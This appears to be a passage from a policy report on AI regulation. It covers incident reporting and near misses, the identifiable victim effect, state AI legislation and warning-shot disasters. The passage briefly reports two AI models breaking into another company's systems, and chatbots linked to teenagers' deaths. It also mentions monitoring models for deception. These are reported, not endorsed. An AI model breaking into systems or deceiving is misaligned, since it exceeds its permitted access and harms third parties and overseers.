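Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and health care. They compared the systems on seven points: their purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

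Near misses matter partly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that investigated only injuries would have ignored most of its evidence about what was going wrong.

However, people may not report their own near misses if they expect punishment. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the two purposes usually require opposite rules. American aviation deals with this by letting pilots and other staff report voluntarily to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975.

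A similar system for railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI may be more like rail than aviation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has almost no unions, whereas unions helped to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

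Compulsory reporting has worked in some cases. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. SB 53 creates a similar loophole by requiring companies to report a theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, since the stolen model may be dangerous long before anyone can connect it to an injury.

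This evidence supports two systems. One could require companies to report a few grave events, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. In the other, a separate body with no power to punish could collect reports of ordinary near misses from employees and researchers. Neither system would find the overcharged borrowers, because someone would still need to check the software's results.

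### False alarms, secrecy and misleading counts

Reporting hazards creates work, much of it wasted. Suppose a developer had to report every apparent deception by its models, and its monitoring software checked 100 million conversations a day. If the software wrongly flagged one conversation in a million, the developer would send officials 100 false reports a day. If each took two hours to check, the checks would occupy 25 people working eight-hour days. One reason the Commission gives for limiting reports to serious incidents is that authorities would otherwise receive many that needed no action. Sidhu and colleagues warn of a similar burden on the companies' own staff.

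A short list of grave events would avoid most of this burden, because thefts of model weights should be rare. But companies also need ways for people to report problems. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38% of the incidents, and automated monitors found the rest.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most of the earlier cases. A detailed report of a theft or a jailbreak could show other attackers what to do, and companies may report more openly if competitors cannot read their reports. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary that omits company names, trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety. New York will start publishing similar summaries a year later. There are so few frontier developers that a summary may have to be vague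 to avoid revealing which company it describes. Confidential reports can alert officials to a danger, but if the officials then do nothing, journalists and campaigners will have little information to use.

Published totals can also mislead. Suppose an AI product has 100 million users and 200 reported incidents in one year, then 400 million users and 400 incidents the next. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has halved, from two per million users to one. Totals also depend on how thoroughly people look for incidents. The OECD finds them by searching news reports, so it may record more when journalists become interested in AI. A developer that tests its models thoroughly may report more near misses than a careless competitor whose models are more dangerous.

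A low count is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 26% every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going ten years without one. Near misses can give earlier evidence, but nobody knows how many to expect for each AI catastrophe. In health care, near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, according to one estimate cited by Wei and Heim. Applying that ratio to AI would be a guess, and a new model could suddenly change the ratio for AI.

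## Do named victims move the public and lawmakers?

Reports of near misses would give officials events and totals to study, but no injured person. How much that disadvantages such risks depends on whether people respond more strongly to one victim than to statistics. Early experiments found that they do, and psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*. Larger, more recent experiments have mostly failed to find it. When researchers emailed state legislators' offices about AI, stories attracted about as much interest as expert information.

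### The original experiments

Identifying a victim usually means revealing something about them, such as their age or face, and people may be responding to that detail. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by identifying victims only by number. They gave students $10 each in tokens, then had them draw cards that made half of them lose it all. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Students who drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who decided before drawing the number gave $2.12. The researchers assigned students to the two versions in groups of ten, so differences between those groups could have contributed to the result.

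They found a smaller difference when they tested the idea with a real charity. They paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each to complete a survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations towards a house for a poor family. In one version the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and in the other it had yet to choose. Nobody learned which family it was. People gave $2.93 on average in the first version and $2.33 in the second, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

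In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who saw a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, gave $2.83 on average. Those who read figures about food shortages affecting millions of Africans gave $1.17.

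The researchers also taught some people about this inconsistency before asking them to donate. These people gave Rokia only $1.36, and they gave the victims described by figures $1.26, hardly more than people who hadn't been taught. In another experiment with 159 people, Rokia's story alone raised $2.38 per person, while her story and the figures together raised $1.43. If these results are right, campaigners who use one victim to draw attention to a widespread harm may lose sympathy by mentioning how widespread it is.

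### Failed replications

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the Rokia experiment in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no effect. Another team repeated a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov, in which people offered the most help to a single sick child whose name, age and picture they saw. In the new version, about 2,000 Americans read about one sick child or eight, with or without these details, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate. The details did not change the donations or the sympathy people reported.

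An earlier review by Lee and Feeley, *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), combined 41 results and found a small average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) If individual gifts typically differ from the average by about $2, as they did in the Rokia experiment, this means an identified victim receives about 20 cents more than an unidentified one. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results, allowing for *publication bias*, which arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. They estimated a correlation of 0.002, which is equivalent to less than one cent.

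Publication bias can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose 200 teams test for an effect that isn't real. By luck, about five will find a statistically significant preference for the identified victim. If all five publish but only 20 of the others do, the 25 published results will show an effect on average. Large studies are less prone to this, because chance affects their results less and journals are more willing to publish them whatever they find. One study in the review had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004.

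The Rokia experiment also had a design flaw. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the two appeals differed in more than the number of victims. Rokia's appeal had a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her, while the other only listed facts. People might have given just as much to a large group if the researchers had presented it in the same way.

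The replications used imaginary donations, whereas Small and colleagues gave people real dollar bills. Imaginary donations might hide a real preference for identifiable victims, because people can be generous to everyone when it costs them nothing. But the Kogut and Ritov experiment that the second team repeated also used imaginary money. Hart and colleagues cite a test of fundraising letters, by Lesner and Rasmussen, in which an identifiable victim did no better than statistics.

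The effect may still exist in some circumstances. Lee and Feeley found it most reliable when the victim was a single child, shown in a photograph, who was poor and bore little responsibility for the problem. A 14-year-old who died after talking to a chatbot is closer to that description than a man police suspect of stealing watches.

Even when a story moves people, they may not act on it. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) describes several experiments in which identifying a child made people report stronger emotions but did not make them more willing to donate. In one, people who read a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer reported stronger emotions than people who read about a hospital's work, but were less willing to give.

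### Support for laws and public spending

Giving a few dollars to a child is also a different decision from supporting a law, and Hart and colleagues asked about both. In their first experiment, 924 Americans saw an appeal about one poor single mother, five, millions, or one mother alongside figures about millions. They then rated three possible bills in Congress, including one to fund emergency food and shelter. Their support for the bills and the amount they promised to donate did not vary with the number of victims. Participants supported the bills much more strongly when the women lived in the United States than when the women lived in Kenya.

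The second experiment, with 1,085 people, described Rokia and "girls across the East African country of Kenya" in almost the same words. The number of victims again made no difference to support for government aid. Both experiments were large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed one as small as Lee and Feeley's estimate.

Some studies have found that an individual story reduces support for a policy. Hart and colleagues describe research by Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare less after a story about one poor person than after information about poverty in general. This may be because people who hear about one person ask what that person did wrong. A government could use this reaction to discredit a critic, as Australian ministers could by giving journalists details from a welfare recipient's file.

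Campaigners worried about future harm can invent a victim, since they have no real one to present. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from an imagined person in the future. The letters, whether general or personalised, did not significantly increase support for climate policies or willingness to donate to an environmental charity. This gives little reason to expect that a fictional victim of an AI catastrophe would win support for a law, though the experiment did not test the effect of a real victim.

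### An experiment on state legislators

Legislators might respond differently from the public, since they hear from campaigners all the time and can change the law. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021.

Each office was randomly assigned one of six emails. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The rest served as the comparison and gave only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also emphasised either ethical and social questions or economic and geopolitical ones. All of them included an invitation to an online seminar about AI.

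The researchers counted an office as engaged if it clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended the seminar. Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the plain emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. The difference was too small to show that stories worked better.

These percentages are relative increases, which can be large even when few offices respond. Suppose each type of email went to 2,433 offices and 5% (an invented figure) of those that got the plain email responded, or about 122. About 163 would have responded to a story and 156 to expert information, a difference of seven.

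The experiment is good evidence that a short story can get a legislator's office to look at AI policy. It is weaker evidence about named victims, because the story about China had no victim. Offices also engaged equally with the ethical and economic emails. If a wrongful arrest attracted unusual attention, the ethical emails should have drawn somewhat more engagement.

Clicks also do not show whether anyone later sponsored a bill or changed their vote. An aide may have clicked without the legislator seeing the email. The emails with a story or fact sheets may have done better partly because they offered something more interesting to click on than an organisation's website.

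Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI also engaged more, which suggests that a story or a fact sheet may matter most while legislators are still forming their views.

### Missing victims in federal documents

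If a case influences officials, we might also expect them to mention it in their documents. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 AI policy documents, about 2,300 pages in all, that the US federal government published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020. He recorded every focusing event mentioned in them. His definition of a focusing event was broader than Birkland's and included technical advances and moves by rival countries.

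Only ten documents mentioned an event that raised social or ethical concerns, such as a scandal, a disaster or a protest. Forty mentioned other kinds of event, usually to do with technology, the economy or international competition, and these made up nearly 96% of all the events mentioned. Wrongful arrests and biased hiring software hardly appeared. Thirteen documents cited statistics about harm, on matters such as poverty or fairness, while 31 cited statistics on subjects such as the economy and education.

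However, 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics in some way, and 41 mentioned fairness or bias. Officials therefore discussed these subjects without saying much about the people harmed. Schiff found that officials often treated ethics as a means to something else, for example by arguing that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

This is only modest evidence that victims had little influence. Most of the documents came from government agencies, which may avoid mentioning scandals even when their staff have them in mind. Schiff did all the coding himself, and another reader might have classified some passages differently. The study period also ended six months after Williams's story became public and more than three years before Sewell Setzer died. Speeches and committee hearings from 2025, when bereaved parents were testifying, would probably look very different.

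### Courts, reporters and campaigns

Victims' names appear often in debates about new rules, even though sympathy for one person may be a weak force. One possible explanation is that victims can be useful to people who want a rule, even if the public feels no special sympathy for them. A victim can give a lawyer a client with standing to sue, a reporter facts to check, and a campaigner an example of what a proposed law would prevent.

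Schiff's research gives some support to the idea that organisations matter more than public outcry. Stories worked when a think tank sent them directly to legislators' offices, but his study of social media found that public discussion of AI's ethics did not lead Congress to pay more attention. In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), he concluded that mainly experts were setting the agenda. These findings predate ChatGPT, which made AI familiar to most voters, so the public may have more influence now.

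Sympathy could still matter in exceptional cases. The average effect of many appeals is a poor guide to the effect of a rare story that millions of people follow for days, like that of the child trapped in the Texas well. Spending an hour with a grieving parent may also affect a senator more than reading a paragraph affects someone taking an online survey. But people remember the stories that succeeded and forget similar ones that attracted no attention, so they overestimate how powerful such stories are.

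A better test of sympathy would measure what legislators do with a real bill. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) provides a model. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center in an interview that he briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature, each on four real bills chosen at random from 16. He could then see whether a briefing changed a member's position.

Researchers could adapt this design by telling half the legislators about a named victim and the other half about the same failure without identifying anyone. If sympathy matters, the first group should support the bill more often. The experiment would have to be large. Briefing 75 members four times each would produce 300 briefings, and with 150 in each group, even a rise in support from 30% to 40% would probably not be statistically significant.

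Many courts assign judges at random, and researchers could use this to study the influence of courts. Some judges are more willing than others to let a lawsuit proceed. If lawsuits cause change, police departments whose cases went to more willing judges should revise their rules more often than departments whose cases went to less willing judges, even when the arrests were equally upsetting.

Researchers could more easily isolate the effect of news coverage by studying cases in which other news crowded out a victim's story. A wrongful arrest that becomes public on the day of a natural disaster will get less coverage for reasons unrelated to the victim. If coverage matters, such cases should lead to fewer bills than similar cases that become public on quiet days.

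Old drafts may be the best evidence about campaigns, because they would show whether a group was already promoting the same provisions before anyone knew of the victim. Researchers could also compare places that had an active campaign but no known victim, such as San Francisco in 2019, with places that had a victim but no campaign.

The known cases are too few for most of these comparisons, and the possible causes often occur together. The New York Times and the ACLU made Robert Williams's arrest public on the same day, so researchers cannot use the dates to separate the effect of the reporting from that of the campaign. Lawmakers' emails, and interviews with the people who drafted the rules, might show whether they were responding to the reporting or the campaign.

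## The cases compared

A named victim prompted a new rule in only a few of these cases. More often, the victim's story helped an existing proposal, or stopped one harmful practice without leading to a lasting law. The table shows, for each case, whether a victim's story came first and shaped the rule, what followed, what the response leaves out, and whether it has lasted.

| Case | Did a victim's story come first and shape the rule? | What followed | What it leaves out | Has it lasted? |
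|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bans on police face recognition | Not for the first bans | Bans in cities and one state | Police elsewhere | At least 20 remain; Virginia and New Orleans reversed theirs |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | Yes | Limits on lineups and arrest warrants after a match | Other police forces | Enforceable until 2028 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Partly; supporters of existing proposals cited it | Algorithm register; EU duty to assess effects on rights | Any duty to prevent the harms an assessment finds | Register continues; EU duty delayed to December 2027 |
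| Robodebt | Yes, through two lawsuits | End of averaging; compensation | A general law on automated decisions | Averaging has not returned; general law still awaited |
| England's exam grades | Yes | Return to teachers' grades | Students who lost out to grade inflation | One-off; Parliament later loosened limits on automated decisions |
| Sewell Setzer | Yes | California's first chatbot law | Age checks; most romantic role-play | Extended in 2026 |
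| Adam Raine | Partly; an earlier bill had similar provisions | California's second chatbot law | Children who enter a false age | Too early to tell |
| Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani | Partly; the idea was older | Federal crime; removal within 48 hours | Makers of image tools | Fully in force since May 2026 |
| Biased health-care score | No named victim | Federal duty to look for biased tools | Whether cost is a fair measure of illness | In force; enforcement uncertain |
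| AI catastrophes | No victim | California's SB 53 | Power to stop a release | In force; similar laws in New York and Illinois |

Williams is the clearest example of a victim whose case led to a rule. Without his lawsuit there would have been no settlement, and the settlement's terms address the mistakes in his case one by one. Setzer's death is the next clearest example, since Senator Padilla used it to argue for California's first chatbot law. But New York passed similar rules the same year, so California might eventually have acted without Setzer's case.

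The cases of Raine, Berry, Mani and the Dutch parents mainly helped proposals that were already circulating. Robodebt's victims brought down the scheme and England's students got the grades their teachers had given them, but neither country responded with a general law on automated decisions. The first face recognition bans and SB 53 passed without a victim's case to prompt them.

### What separates the cases

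Almost every case had an organised campaign, so having one does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Campaigners helped both the English students and the American families, and three groups sponsored SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Lacking a campaign may still be a serious handicap. Nobody organised the patients disadvantaged by the health-care score, and none is known to have received any money.

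A remedy that officials can adopt at once helps more. Berry's family wanted a website to delete some pictures, and a law could require that. The Dutch had already written a questionnaire for assessing algorithms when EU negotiators were looking for one. But an easy remedy for the victims can remove the pressure for a wider rule. English ministers had the teachers' grades on file, so they could end the protests in four days without changing any law. Australia's Parliament took eight days to pass a bill protecting Robodebt compensation, while the government was still working on a general framework for automated decisions.

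A clear culprit seems likely to matter just as much, since campaigners could then say who should pay. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 4,743 reports about them. They recorded who built each system, who used it and whom it harmed. They then studied the 48 incidents tagged with a "response", which usually means that a developer or user of the system publicly acknowledged what happened.

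They found that identifying a responsible party did not ensure accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or user, mostly deepfakes, seemed to create the greatest demand for legislation. They also found tentative signs that organisations got fuller responses than individuals, such as a formal investigation where an individual might get a blog post.

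The numbers behind this are weak because the database depends on what journalists cover, and its editors began tagging responses only in 2023. A company that pays a victim under a confidential settlement may also never publish anything that counts as a response. Still, the finding about deepfakes is plausible, because an anonymous person who makes fake nudes has no lobbyists to oppose regulation. In Robodebt, everybody knew the government was responsible, but it also had most of the control over new laws.

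This suggests that the cases differ most in how heavily a rule burdens those it regulates and how much power they have to resist it. The Take It Down Act passed the House almost unanimously, and large websites can afford to remove pictures on request. California's first chatbot bill and SB 53 both lost their independent audits, though only the chatbot bill had a victim's mother testifying for it. Detroit accepted strict rules on lineups, but its police kept the software. Ten well-known cases can't prove this, partly because people forget the victims whose cases led to no new rules.

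### Counting state laws

If lawmakers neglect dangers that have no victims, one might expect them to pass fewer laws against those dangers. American states are a good place to check, because they have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* counted 136 state laws enacted that year by 21 November, of which 65 concerned deepfakes and 19 regulated only the public sector's use of AI. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives full-year totals of 144 laws, 67 of them on deepfakes.

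The best count for 2026 covers only the first half of the year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports 109 AI laws by 1 July but gives no totals for deepfakes or government use.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 144 | 109 |
| Deepfakes | 67 | No total given |
| Public-sector use only | 19, to 21 November | No total given |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
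| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 2 | 0 |

California and New York passed the two chatbot laws in 2025. A looser definition would add at least three more from MultiState's list, such as a Maine law against passing off a chatbot as a person. The two laws on catastrophic risk came from the same two states. In 2026 Connecticut adopted one part of their approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

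According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), Illinois's governor signed a frontier AI law on 6 July that requires the leading developers to have outsiders audit them every year. The law came just too late to be included in the July count. California and New York require no such audits. The Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

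California added to the chatbot total later in the year, and by mid-September Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

Deepfake bills also became law more often than AI bills overall. According to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, governors signed 68 of the 301 deepfake bills introduced, or about 23%, compared with less than 11% of all AI bills. Most were about sexual deepfakes, where victims are easy to identify and few people will defend the culprit.

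Both the cases of named victims and federal policy seem to have contributed to the rise in chatbot laws. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, says the lawsuits over Setzer and Raine strengthened the push for legislation, and Brennen finds that most of the new laws build on the two from 2025. Brennen also points to President Trump's order of December 2025, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws but said the federal government should leave child safety to the states. Legislators who wanted to regulate AI without a federal challenge therefore had good reason to choose children's chatbots over frontier models.

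### Why the counts do not measure neglect

The totals depend heavily on the definition of an AI law. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, counts 159 laws for 2025, while MultiState found 144. Hayden analysed 276 laws from 2023 to 2025, including budgets that paid for AI courses at universities. For the same three years, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27, because it includes only laws with implications for private companies that develop or use AI. Counts of bills also vary widely. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, puts 64 bills in a combined category for biometrics and deepfakes, while MultiState found 301 on deepfakes alone.

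Some problems also need more laws than others. Each state has its own criminal code, so making fake nudes a state crime everywhere takes about fifty laws. Hayden counts 82 deepfake laws in 38 states. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so if one state makes a company improve its safeguards, people everywhere benefit. Two strong laws on frontier models could therefore achieve more than sixty deepfake laws, though the ones California and New York passed are not very strong.

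State legislators paid some attention to frontier models in 2025. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025), frontier models account for 2.9% of the industry-focused bills it tracked, compared with 3.8% for chatbots, 5.4% for AI safety and 14.6% for government use. Interest has since spread, and nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 considered AI bills (CCIA, 2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects that inconsistent state laws raise companies' costs. That objection is one reason a bill can fail even if legislators take the danger seriously.

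Neglect means doing less about a danger than it deserves, so a count of laws can't show neglect without an estimate of the danger's size. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year may think two laws are plenty, while someone who puts it at one in ten would think even forty inadequate.

A better test would be whether laws prompted by harm to named victims keep other laws from passing. There is little sign of this so far. California and New York were the first states to regulate both companion chatbots and frontier models, all within about a year. Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025 and frontier developers in 2026. But these states may be more inclined than others to regulate technology. If so, limited legislative time could still force other states to choose between the two kinds of law.

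The evidence of neglect is stronger for diffuse harm. Brennen and colleagues report that all of the dozens of "comprehensive" bills against algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025. Colorado passed such a law in 2024 but cut it back considerably in 2026. Brennen and colleagues partly blame the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes, which has nothing to do with whether a victim is known. Derek Mobley's lawsuit over hiring software had been public since 2023, but a well-known plaintiff wasn't enough to save the bills.

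### Does one fear crowd out another?

Many critics make the opposite complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts from the people AI is already hurting. *Big bang, low bar* describes several of these critics, including the editors of *Nature*, who wanted less discussion of a future doomsday and more of present risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 in Britain.

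Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It had no consistent effect on their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. People also thought AI more likely to cause immediate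 harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a survey respondent can call every danger serious, while a committee with time for one more hearing has to choose which danger to address.

The reverse question, whether hearing about present victims makes people care less about a catastrophe, matters more here. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate risks, then asked its members about existential ones. Their article charts the answers but reports no test of this effect. Their data are public, so another researcher could run one.

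Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. This leaves open whether such messages raise, lower or have no effect on concern about catastrophe in particular. No published experiment seems to settle this, and none seems to have been done on legislators. Researchers could send some legislators' offices the story of a teenager's death, send others nothing, and then offer every office a single briefing, on either chatbots or frontier models.

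### The argument for preparing early

*Algorithmic Black Swans*, which the legal scholar Noam Kolt wrote while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, makes a detailed case for acting before a disaster. A "black swan" is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's argument has roughly six premises.

1. New abilities can appear in AI systems without warning, so new dangers can too.
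2. A more capable system is not necessarily a safer one.
3. Overlooking rare, extreme events can be enormously costly, as Covid-19 showed.
4. Companies will not prevent such events unprompted, because they are racing one another and would not bear most of the harm.
5. Lawmakers tend to overlook these events as well, and the rules they were proposing dealt mainly with immediate harms.
6. Societies can prepare for events they cannot predict, as they try to do for epidemics and financial crises.

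Kolt concludes that governments should regulate with large-scale harm in mind before it happens.

The first two premises are well supported. Kolt cites a model that failed at logic and mathematics questions but became almost perfect after its developers trained it for much longer. In another study, stronger language models gave less truthful answers to certain questions than weaker ones did.

Simple arithmetic supports the fourth premise. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion. The company's owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would therefore benefit the world overall, but it would cost the owners more than they could expect to lose without it.

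The fifth premise is now partly out of date. The EU added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models to its AI Act before adopting it, and three American states now have laws on frontier models. Lawmakers can evidently respond to the threat of a disaster before one happens, though two of those states gave up the power to stop a dangerous release.

The sixth premise is the hardest to defend, because it is unclear how anyone could write a rule against something unforeseeable. Kolt answers that regulators should use several kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, keep testing new ones, and choose measures that governments can expand quickly. This approach is sensible and doesn't require an accurate forecast. Kolt also wants regulators to give worst cases more weight when they compare costs and benefits. This advice is riskier, because people can imagine a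 worst case for almost any technology, and regulators would need a way to decide which to take seriously.

Kolt's black swans are broader than the catastrophes in SB 53. They include automated systems that slowly distort a society's values or weaken its political institutions. Such harms may never produce an incident that everybody can recognize, so waiting for one would work even less well than it would for a stolen weapon design.

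### What injuries teach

The best reply to Kolt is that real injuries give regulators information they would not have thought to look for. Experts in 2018 trying to imagine the dangers of facial recognition might well have listed racial bias and mass surveillance, but they would probably not have guessed that Detroit detectives would show a lineup to someone who had never seen the thief in person. That detail emerged in Williams's case and led to the settlement's rules on lineups.

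Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk-based rules have predictable faults of their own. These rules use tools such as impact assessments and audits to manage dangers in advance. Regulators who write them usually assume that people will use the technology, and then try to repair it. The rules work best on harms that officials can measure, and they can make a political choice look like a technical one.

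Virginia's law on police face searches fits this description. The state replaced its ban with limits that included a minimum test score for the software. This turned the question of whether police should run these searches at all into a question about accuracy.

Kaminski's most important point here is that risk regulation usually isn't designed to compensate injured people. It can also hide those whose losses are hard to quantify, who are often already marginalised. If a frontier developer breaks SB 53, the state can seek a penalty, but the law gives people hurt by the model no new right to damages. By contrast, California's first chatbot law, which drew on a named victim's story, lets an injured user sue.

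Lawsuits also produce what Kaminski calls feedback. Each one can force a company to explain a particular failure and give it a financial reason not to repeat it, whereas a company may fill in the same risk assessment every year without learning anything. The Raines' complaint, for example, addresses specific changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions, which a general assessment might omit.

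But lawsuits provide feedback only about harms that somebody notices and can afford to bring to court. They would not have helped the patients with biased scores, who did not know about the scores. After a catastrophe, a company could not pay its victims even if they won, as the arithmetic above shows. Kaminski's criticism is therefore a good argument for adding compensation and a right to sue to laws against catastrophe, but not for waiting. The SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals in Congress, would combine government testing with liability for harm to other people.

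### Would a smaller disaster help?

People who want stronger rules sometimes expect a "warning shot", an AI disaster serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. They disagree about what would follow.

Optimists can point to the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended years of deadlock in Congress and led to a substantial law. It helped that legislators had been debating oil pollution long before the spill. AI legislation may now be at a similar stage, with several bills waiting for votes.

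Others fear a hasty response. After the Dutch scandal, the government's flat-rate compensation reportedly went to thousands of people who did not qualify, while the worst-hit families waited. In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models without publishing its evidence. Officials could go much further after a disaster that killed many people, when few would want to defend an AI company.

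A third possibility is that policy barely changes. School shootings in the United States have seldom changed it, despite the attention they get. After two OpenAI models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, members of Congress proposed tougher bills but had passed none by early December. That incident did not centre on an injured person, so a deadly one might have more effect. It would also give companies more reason to oppose new rules, because legislators would be considering costlier ones.

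Even a strong response could address the wrong danger. If the first disaster were a cyberattack, legislators might write detailed rules on hacking and postpone rules on AI help with biological weapons. The attack would be evidence that AI can cause serious harm, but little evidence of which harm comes next. Following Kolt's advice to use several kinds of regulation would help.

There may also be no smaller failure to serve as a warning before a catastrophe. If one in five serious AI failures were catastrophic, there would be a one in five chance that the first one was. Waiting for a warning also means waiting for people to get hurt, when reports of near misses could provide some of the same information beforehand.

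The earlier cases suggest that after a disaster, legislators tend to adopt whichever remedy is most readily available, so it matters whether that is a careful bill or a minister's improvised promise. Congress's proposals on frontier models could therefore be useful even if none passes soon. Companies, researchers and civil liberties groups can argue over who may halt a model, on what evidence and with what right of appeal, while there is still time to change the answers.
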